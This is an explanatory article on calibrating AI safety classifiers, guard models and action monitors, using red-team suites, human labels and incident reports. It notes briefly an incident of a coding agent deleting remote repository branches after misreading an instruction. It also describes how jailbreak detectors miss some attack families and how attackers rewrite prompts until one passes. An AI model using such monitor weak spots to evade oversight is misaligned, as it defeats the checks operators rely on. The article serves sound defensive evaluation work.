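# Calibrating AI Safety Classifiers Against Red-Team Tests, Human Labels and Incident Reports

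## What does it mean to calibrate a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how dangerous a piece of text, an image or a proposed action is. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, add these classifiers because safety training does not stop every harmful answer. Calibrating a classifier broadly means finding out how far people can rely on its scores by comparing them with outside evidence, mostly from collections of known attacks, human judgements and records of harm in actual use.

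Safety classifiers do three jobs. A guard model screens prompts and answers in a running product so that the operator can block what it flags. Usually, a language model reads the conversation and written instructions, labels the content safe or unsafe, and names a category for unsafe content (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*). A judge is used in testing to decide whether an attack got a harmful answer from the model under test. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. An action monitor checks what an AI agent is about to do. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether risky commands can run, instead of a person having to approve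 them.

### Reading a single score

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free guard model, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The model scored the image 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged it only for violence.

An operator has to know what the 0.86 measures before asking whether it is accurate. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. An image from a war film fits that definition, so the flag is correct. But the flag doesn't measure whether the image would hurt anybody. A film archive will want to allow it, and an app for small children probably won't. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful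 content it is refusing to provide.

A score of 0.86 naturally suggests that about 86 of every hundred images scored near that value belong in the category. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) encouraged that reading by announcing that the scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. The evidence published since does not test this claim. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a result of 0.875 for violence, on text only, from evaluations run in September 2024. This result is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank violating items above harmless ones. Halving every score would not change it. The result therefore supports using the model to sort content, but does not show whether a score of 0.86 means an 86%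 probability.

To act on a classifier's scores, the operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any item that scores at or above it. The right threshold depends heavily on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a guard system in which a first classifier screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. A mistaken flag at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't affect what the user sees, so Anthropic could let that stage flag freely. A classifier whose flags immediately trigger refusals must flag much more selectively.

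### Error rates and the base-rate problem

Once a threshold is set, each item falls into one of four groups: harmful and flagged, harmful and missed, harmless and flagged, or harmless and passed. The miss rate is the share of *harmful* items that the classifier fails to flag, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of *harmless* items that it flags. Precision is the share of *flagged* items that are harmful. People often confuse the miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision, which all have different denominators.

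These quantities are related through prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Suppose a classifier that most people would call good, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, screens a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

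Of 10,890 flags, 900 are right, a precision of about 8%. A moderator who works through the queue will find eleven harmless messages for each harmful one. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Even perfect recall would raise the classifier's precision only to 9%. For even half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.09%. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier has a precision of 99%, so a precision figure is close to useless unless the prevalence is reported with it.

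Actual prevalence may be even lower than 0.1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the precision of the classifier in the table falls to about 4% and just under 1%, respectively. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It also calls its prevalence estimates provisional. They come from the same kind of imperfect detection that they would help to assess.

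Stefan Axelsson had already made this argument in computer security in 2000, about software that watches networks for intruders, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* revisited it in 2022. Most of the newer machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one in a hundred harmless events, with a rare exception as low as one in a thousand.

The formula takes *r* and *f* as given, but both depend on the classifier's threshold and on the population of items it is applied to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested guard models built to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark, although both sets of questions are harmless. The paper attributes the gap to the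 classifiers' limited grasp of complex technical content, and reports that larger classifiers generally did better. A company with many professional chemists among its customers would still want to know which figure is closer to the rate on its own harmless traffic.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found the same problem when thresholds moved from curated prompts to real ones. It tested detectors that read a language model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. It set each threshold so that 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, would trigger a flag. On prompts from real users, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, so some deviation was expected, but chance alone would not raise nearly all of the rates. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers changed little, so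 hidden attacks in the user data were not the cause either.

### Two senses of "calibrate"

In machine learning, calibration usually concerns probabilities. Liu and colleagues give the standard definition, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. As Liu and colleagues explain, the typical guard model produces a raw number for each possible label word, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and a formula rescales those numbers so that they add up to one. The rescaled scores look like probabilities, but nothing in this process ensures that they match observed frequencies, so this has to be tested. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested a set of guard models and found that two of the strongest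 classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates than their accuracy would suggest.

In measurement science, calibration has an older meaning. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines it as a two-step operation. The first step relates an instrument's readings to values supplied by a measurement standard, with the uncertainty of both. The second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement result. For a safety classifier, the reading is the flag or score, and the nearest thing to a standard is a gold set, a collection of items that people, usually experts, have labelled with special care. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies both steps to LLM judges. Humans and the judge label the same calibration set, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the judge's recall and specificity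 (one minus the false-alarm rate). Those estimates are then used to interpret the judge's verdicts on items that no human has seen. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) took the first step with 600 human-labelled responses and reported its automated judge's miss and false-alarm rates by type of harm and by target model, with confidence intervals.

A classifier can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose one scores every harmful message 0.99 and every harmless message 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 separates them without error, but the scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because none of the messages scored 0.6 are harmful. A classifier that scores every message in the million-message stream 0.001 has perfectly calibrated probabilities, but with the same threshold it catches no harmful messages.

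Prevalence also affects calibration in the probability sense. Suppose a score of 0.8 is exactly right on a test set that is half harmful, so the odds of harm at that score are 4 to 1. In traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, but the kinds of harmful and harmless messages are the same, the odds at that score fall to 4 to 999, which is a 0.4% chance of harm.

Developers also use "calibration" loosely to mean changing a threshold. OpenAI warns in its guide that custom policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time" because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. Metrologists would call that adjustment and distinguish it from calibration, because an operator should measure an instrument's error before correcting it.

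### What each kind of evidence samples

If error rates belong to populations, then the thing to ask about any piece of evidence is which population it came from.

A red-team suite is a collection of known or purpose-made attacks, so it covers only attacks that somebody thought of. It can help estimate the miss rate, because every item is harmful and the tester knows how many there are. A suite made up only of attacks can't measure the false-alarm rate, which requires harmless items, or precision in use, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in real traffic. Even the miss rate holds only for attacks like those in the suite, which testers usually pick for being difficult. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the tool's action monitor missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and cautions against treating this as the miss rate on real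 traffic. The real rate could be lower, because everyday harmful actions may be more obvious than a red-teamer's best work, or higher, because they may be of a kind that no red-teamer tried.

Human labels cover only the items sent for review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the company's routes: automated systems pick out suspect content, users and outside parties report it, staff may review flagged content, and people can appeal penalties. Labels on flagged items give precision directly. They also give a decent estimate of the false-alarm rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the operator knows the total volume. In the example above, reviewers would count 9,990 false alarms, and dividing by the total volume of one million gives a rate very close to 1%.

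An operator can set an upper limit on its estimate of the false-alarm rate without labels, since false alarms cannot outnumber flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for the earlier generation of the system. If every refusal had been a mistake, the false-alarm rate would have been only about 0.38%. The paper nonetheless lists this low refusal rate among the things that limited the system's use in practice.

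The miss rate can't be estimated from labels on flagged messages alone, because missed messages never enter the review queue. Reviewers also need to label a random sample of the messages the classifier passed, and that sample has to be large. In the table, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged messages are misses, so a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them should expect to find about one. This also assumes that the reviewers are right, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

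Incident reports cover only harm that someone noticed and reported. Each reported case that got past a working classifier is a confirmed miss in real use, sometimes of a kind that no test included. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases for its coding agents; one entry records an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. A log can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful events went unreported. If users report five of the 100 misses in the example, an operator who adds those five to the 900 correct flags and treats the total as all the harm that occurred will calculate a miss rate of 0.6%, when the real rate is 10%.

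## Do the scores behave like probabilities, and where should the threshold be set?

A typical guard model's score comes from the step just before it writes "safe" or "unsafe". At each step a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a higher logit means a likelier token. Liu and colleagues keep only the logits of the two label tokens and rescale them. With *u* for the "unsafe" logit, *s* for the "safe" logit and *d* = *u* − *s*:

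score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

The score depends only on the gap *d*. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. If further training doubled every gap, every score would move toward 0 or 1, but the guard would still make the same mistakes.

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their scores can be extreme. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from one such guard, which reads both images and text, were zero or one. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall, because a threshold can't separate items with the same score. Na was promoting a rival guard that skips the reasoning, but anyone with access to the logits can easily check for the problem.

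Outsiders can't do that check on most commercial services. Liu and colleagues left these services out of their tests because the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. That includes the 0.86 that OpenAI's model gave the war film.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To compare scores with outcomes, a tester sorts labelled items into bins by confidence, the probability the guard gives to the label it picked. With two labels, confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. For example, a score of 0.03 is a "safe" verdict with 97% confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence against the share of its verdicts that were right. A perfectly calibrated guard has all its points on the diagonal, while an overconfident one has points below it.

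The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here is the calculation for an invented guard and 1,000 test items.

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
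| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 760 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.061 |

The ECE is 9.1%. The guard is right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 92%.

The ECE depends on where the tester draws the bins. Suppose the top bin contains 380 items with a confidence of 0.96, all classified correctly, and 380 with a confidence of 1.00, of which 80% are classified correctly. The bin's average confidence is still 0.98 and its accuracy still 0.90, but the guard is underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second, so the errors partly cancel. Splitting the bin into these two groups raises the ECE from 9.1% to 12.1%, although the guard hasn't changed.

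Small samples push ECE upward because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so gaps due to chance don't cancel out. Liu and colleagues measured how ECE varied with the chatbot whose answers a guard was classifying. For Meta's Llama Guard 2, it ranged from 5.8% for one chatbot to 39.4% for another. Each chatbot's group had between 33 and 69 answers, spread over 15 bins, so some of that variation is probably noise.

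Easy items can also dominate the average. On GPT-4's answers to a set of attack prompts, all nine guards in the same study had an ECE of 0.0%. The attacks had failed, and any guard can recognise a refusal as plain as GPT-4's. On GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 39.1%. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all messages are harmless and most are obviously so, a low ECE is little evidence that a guard is well calibrated on the few messages that matter.

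### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu and colleagues ran the first broad test, covering nine guard models and 12 datasets. WildGuard was the best calibrated on prompts, with an average expected calibration error of 14.4%, and MD-Judge was the best on answers, with 11.4%. Both figures are above 10%, which the paper classes as poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard all gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Three of the nine guards (MD-Judge and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis) were not overconfident. Most of the guards missed harmful items more often than they flagged harmless ones, so much of the misplaced confidence was in "safe" verdicts. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

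In one of the paper's best-known results, WildGuard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts. The paper presents this as a warning about relying on a guard that classifies well. The figures do show bad calibration, but they don't mean that WildGuard was confidently wrong a third of the time. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 35 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Either WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these prompts, or the two figures come from different outputs of the model. Llama Guard's results have the same oddity on a set of 100 harmful prompts, where it missed 13% and had an ECE of 32.6%.

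Newer guards are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 12 released guards with its own, LLaDA-Guard, on seven test sets. It also reported the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is 2.3 when a guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 when it gives 0.001.

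| Guard | Average ECE | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have nearly the same expected calibration error (ECE), but Llama Guard 4's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is more than three times as high. It is also higher than 0.69, the NLL of a guard that scores every item 0.5, so Llama Guard 4 must make some extremely confident mistakes, which barely affect ECE. Llama Guard 4 also does worse than its predecessor on both measures. These results come from LLaDA-Guard's developers, whose own guard ranks first, but they had no obvious stake in the order of the others.

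The averages also hide large differences between test sets. Llama Guard 4's ECE was 3.4% on one set of answers and 27.1% on BeaverTails. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards for semantic robustness and reports that this cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%, which still left Llama Guard 3 8B at 23% or more. It found that IBM's Granite Guardian models were relatively well calibrated before this training. In *Safety Reconstructed*, though, the smaller Granite Guardian had the highest average ECE of all, 25.8%, largely because its ECE was 65% on a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

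Changing the format of the input harms calibration even more. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested guards on formats that were new to them, such as logs of an agent's actions or a policy written by the operator. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one such format. An operator who uses a guard built for chat to monitor agents can't assume that its scores are still calibrated.

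Many operators moderate with a general-purpose language model instead of a dedicated guard. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) tested six such models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The models were from an older generation, that of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. All six were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. All six also had a worse negative log-likelihood (NLL) than a constant score of 0.5 would have had.

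Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. An operator who picked the model with the lowest overall ECE in Hu's main ranking would choose OLMo-2-7B. Its overall ECE was 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items, and its ECE on harmful items was 31%. Only Qwen2.5-32B had a lower overall ECE, and Hu leaves it out of that ranking. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

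Four dedicated guards did better on average than the general models in Hu's test, with ECEs of 8% to 18%. Some of that advantage may come from overlap between the training data for WildGuard and Aegis and the benchmarks of the same names.

### Two ways to repair a score

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the logits by a constant *T*, the temperature:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*))

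The operator collects labelled items that the guard didn't train on, records the gap *d* for each, and finds the *T* that gives the lowest NLL. The guard then divides every gap by that *T*. An overconfident guard needs a *T* above 1. With a *T* of 5, a gap of 4 produces a score of 0.69 instead of 0.98.

Dividing every gap by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of items. It also doesn't change the sign of any gap, and a score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the gap is positive, so labels can change at any threshold except 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.2 before scaling and 11 after it, so an operator who rescales the scores but leaves the threshold at 0.9 will flag far fewer items. To keep flagging the same items, the operator would need to lower the threshold to about 0.61.

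Hu fitted one temperature per model, from 2.7 to 9.0, and cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, but the model was right on only 54% of items, so the scaling mostly lowered its confidence toward 50%. Temperature scaling can improve the calibration of a bad classifier's scores, but it doesn't improve its decisions.

The same method worked much less well for Liu and colleagues. It lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on answers from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. The most likely reason is that they fitted the temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and used it for all the others, while Hu fitted it on a random half of the items and tested on the other half. When Liu and colleagues fitted it on 100 examples from the collection they were testing on, Llama Guard's ECE on prompts was 19.9%,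 compared with 26.0% using the XSTest temperature and 28.6% with no scaling. A hundred labelled items from an operator's own traffic may be more useful for fitting the temperature than a large public benchmark, provided they include enough harmful ones.

Contextual calibration is meant to remove a guard's built-in bias toward one label, and it needs no labelled items. The operator replaces the user's message with a blank space, keeps the guard's usual instructions, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For each real message, the operator divides each label's probability by its probability on the blank, then rescales the two results to add up to one.

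The method can go wrong, as it does with WildGuard, which rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.10 then gets 0.10/0.005 = 20 for "unsafe" and 0.90/0.995 = 0.90 for "safe", which makes its new unsafe score 0.96. The method multiplies every prompt's odds of being unsafe by the same number, so the ranking stays the same, but at a threshold of 0.5, any prompt that used to score above 0.005 is now flagged. WildGuard's ECE therefore fell to almost zero on two test sets made up entirely of harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, which is mostly harmless. A blank prompt is in fact safe, so a guard that rates it safe with high confidence isn't necessarily biased.

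The other five guards that Liu and colleagues tested on prompts improved with contextual calibration, by 0.2 to 2.9 points on average. On answers, it often made calibration worse, and MD-Judge's ECE tripled to 33.3%. A variant called batch calibration estimates the guard's lean towards one label from its average output over a batch of unlabelled messages. It did badly on sets that were all harmful, and may also do badly on a stream that is 99.9% harmless, which is almost as lopsided.

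Both repairs require access to the logits. If a provider hides them, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Hu found that these stated confidences were better calibrated than the raw token probabilities for all six models, but worse at ranking the likely errors.

Recalibration also applies only to the exact prompt it was fitted on. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-alarm rate on a set of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73% and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. Anyone who edits the prompt template should refit the temperature.

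### Correcting the score for prevalence

Even a perfectly repaired score is a probability for the mix of items on which the operator fitted it. In the earlier example, a score of 0.8 from a balanced test set meant a 0.4% chance of harm in real traffic. The general correction works on odds. If harmful items make up a share *q* of the calibration set and a share *p* of the traffic:

odds in traffic = odds on the calibration set × [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

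If a classifier is calibrated on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an item is harmful are 9 to 1. In traffic where 0.1% of items are harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, assuming the traffic differs from the calibration set only in its share of harmful items.

| Score calibrated on a balanced set | Probability of harm when 0.1% of traffic is harmful |
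|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

Nearly everything an operator wants to know about rare harm depends on differences between scores above 0.9. A standard ten-bin ECE puts all of those scores in one bin, and a guard that rounds them to 1 erases the differences. Few test sets are large enough to check whether scores of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to different rates of harm, so probabilities at this end of the scale are mostly extrapolation.

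The correction assumes that harmful traffic looks like the harmful test items and harmless traffic like the harmless ones, and that only the proportions differ. *Beyond AUROC* gave a reason to doubt this, because its detectors raised more false alarms on real users' prompts than on curated ones. The operator also has to know the prevalence of harmful traffic. *Safety Reconstructed* turns LLaDA-Guard's output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe are equally common, and notes that the true ratio is often unknown. If the estimated prevalence is too low by a factor of three, the odds are too low by the same factor.

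### Costs, reviewers and categories

Once the score is a usable probability, the threshold follows from what the two kinds of error cost. Let *p* now be one item's probability of harm. Flagging the item costs C_FA, the cost of a false alarm, if it turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Passing it costs C_miss if it turns out to be harmful, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

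*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/101, or about 1%. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

That 1% threshold applies to the probability in real traffic. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it corresponds to a score of 0.91 on the balanced scale, so the item in the table with a score of 0.9 falls just below it. For a guard with a temperature of 5, a balanced score of 0.91 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.99999. An operator who stores raw scores to two decimal places can't apply this threshold and should store the logits instead.

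Hu uses the same two costs to compare whole classifiers. With false alarms costing 1 and misses costing λ, the average cost per item is

(1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Hu concludes that OLMo has the lowest expected loss of the compared models when harm is rare, but the comparison leaves out using no classifier. If 1% of cases are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo's expected loss is 0.15, while flagging nothing gives 0.10. Llama Guard 3 beats flagging nothing, at 0.08 on the six benchmarks that Hu used for dedicated guards. OLMo may still be useful here, but its default threshold suits settings where harm is common, and the operator would have to raise it a lot.

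The hard part of setting a threshold is putting numbers on how bad each kind of error is, and no calibration method helps with that. What happens after a flag matters as much as the harm. Na ran a guard after every sentence of a chatbot's answer and let it cut the answer off. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, a rate few companies would accept in a chatbot they ship.

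If a person can check doubtful items, there are two thresholds to set. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 10, a miss has a loss of 1,000, and a review has a loss of 5 and always gets the right answer. If *p* is the probability that an item is harmful, review has a lower expected loss than passing when *p* exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when 1 − *p* is below 5/10, so when *p* exceeds 50%. The guard therefore passes everything below 0.5%, blocks everything above 50%, and sends the rest to a person. Pham and colleagues point out that overconfident mistakes let harm through without review, while underconfident correct verdicts flood the review queue. Their training method penalises overconfidence more heavily because they think reviewers can absorb some excess caution.

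If a team can read only 2,000 of the 10,890 flagged messages in the earlier example, it should read the 2,000 with the highest probabilities, which sets the threshold at the probability of the 2,000th message. For this, the classifier only has to rank messages well. Calibrated probabilities help the operator decide whether the team is big enough. If the 2,000th message has a 5% chance of being harmful, stopping there makes sense only if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad needs more reviewers, because the next hundred messages would contain about five harmful ones.

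In Hu's test, sending the least confident half of the items to people reduced the average error rate on the remaining half from 26% to 15%. The benefit depended on how well confidence ranked the errors. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because it doesn't change the ranking. No large service could send half of its traffic to people. The error rates also cover only the automated half, so they don't include the reviewers' mistakes.

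Categories of harm need separate thresholds because they differ in prevalence and in how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With OpenAI's prevalence estimates for suicidal thinking (0.05%) and for psychosis or mania (0.01%), the thresholds on a balanced scale would be 0.95 and 0.99, even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm in both categories. Each category would also need its own temperature, but there is little published evidence on this. Liu and colleagues tested only the safe/unsafe verdict, because guards and datasets categorize harms differently. False alarms also add up across categories. Ten categories with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% each could together flag as many as 5% of harmless messages.

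A separate threshold doesn't help when a guard doesn't cover the harm. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items that Hu took from BeaverTails, which has 14 types.

### Conformal risk control

Some operators would rather set a limit on misses than put a price on them. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen target, α. It needs no calibrated probabilities and no estimate of prevalence, only a set of *n* harmful examples with their scores. The operator picks the highest threshold for which

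(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 52 harmful examples and a target of 5%, one miss gives 2/53, or 3.8%, which is within the target. Two misses give 3/53, or 5.7%, which is above it. The operator therefore sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 52 scores, so the classifier misses only the lowest-scoring example.

The guarantee comes from a symmetry argument. If the next harmful message comes from the same source as the 52 examples, all 53 are interchangeable, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank by score. It slips past the threshold only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2/53. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new message, which might be a miss. With fewer than 19 examples, even a threshold that misses none of them can't guarantee a 5% target, so the only safe choice is to flag everything. A 1% target takes at least 99 examples.

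The guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 52 examples the operator might have drawn. For the set the operator has, there is about a 26% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. To be 95% sure of staying below 5% while allowing one miss, the operator would need 93 examples. The method also doesn't limit false alarms. If one of the examples is subtle enough to score 0.02, the threshold may be set there and flag much of the harmless traffic.

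The argument requires the next harmful message to be a random draw from the same source as the examples. Attackers violate this requirement because they look at what the guard blocks and rewrite the message until a version gets through, so that version has been selected for its low score. Repeated attempts can succeed even without this adaptation. Someone who sends 20 independent harmful requests, each with a 3.8% chance of passing, will get at least one through about 54% of the time.

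Llama Guard 3 was much less well calibrated on jailbreak prompts than on plainly worded ones. Liu and colleagues found that it missed five of 239 plainly worded harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, or 2.1%. Adding one to both counts to allow for the next prompt gives 6/240, or 2.5%, so its usual threshold would have met a 5% target. But its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 8.8% on these prompts to 46.2% on HarmBench prompts generated by jailbreak methods. Prompt length did not explain the problem, since short jailbreak prompts produced an ECE at least as high as long ones. A guarantee based on the plain prompts would have applied only to other plain prompts, not to jailbreaks.

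## What can a red-team suite show about a classifier?

Recall on a red-team suite applies only to attacks like the ones in it, so a reader needs to know who made those attacks and how.

### Where the attacks come from

Some suites are hand-written. XSTest, for example, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones containing words that usually appear in unsafe requests. Other suites use prompts from real users. According to Artificial Analysis, ToxicChat's test set holds about 5,000 prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo, and roughly 7% of them are toxic. Artificial Analysis compares guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models itself.

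Software can also generate attacks in bulk. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. Thousands of such attacks can still be variations on a few ideas. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme, which pays outsiders who break a system. Bounty hunters react to what the classifier blocks, as a real adversary would, but they are expensive and their attacks are tailored to one system.

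An attack that wouldn't get a harmful answer even from an unprotected model shouldn't count as a miss. When Anthropic replayed a random tenth of its bounty queries to a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because people had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that the harmful meaning was gone. Anthropic therefore removed from its generated suite the prompts that failed on an unprotected model. *Beyond AUROC* presents its recall figures as detection of attack prompts, not as harm prevented.

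A suite doesn't show how prevalent unsafe prompts are in traffic. XSTest is 44% unsafe by design, and ToxicChat's 7% reflects the visitors to one demo. Because precision depends on prevalence, the first section's example classifier, which has a precision of 8% in traffic, would reach 87% on ToxicChat with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

### Scoring by attack family

A tester should fix the threshold on harmless traffic before looking at any attacks. To allow a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester scores a sample of harmless messages and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. The tester then calculates recall separately for each attack family, meaning a group of attacks built by the same method.

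In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on curated prompts raised too many false alarms on real users' prompts, and correcting the thresholds greatly reduced recall. With a curated threshold, the MTK detector caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 across 12 families, but it flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, its false-alarm rate fell to 5.4% and its average recall fell to 57.0%.

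That average covers some very different results. These are MTK's figures for two of the models it guarded, with thresholds set on real users' prompts:

| Attack family | Recall, Llama-2 | Recall, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 94% | 11% |
| PAIR | 77% | 91% |
| DrAttack | 58% | 12% |
| SAA | 11% | 100% |
| Zulu | 3% | 69% |
| Average of all 12 families | 57% | 61% |

The two averages are close, but the weak spots differ. An attacker targeting the Llama-2 system has no reason to use all 12 families equally and would do best with Zulu, so the lowest recall in the table is more useful to a defender than the average. Recall falls when the limit on false alarms is tighter. With a 1% limit, none of the detectors that read internal activity averaged more than 41.6% recall on any of the four models tested.

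### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports separate results for two main systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively participated. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They had ten target questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

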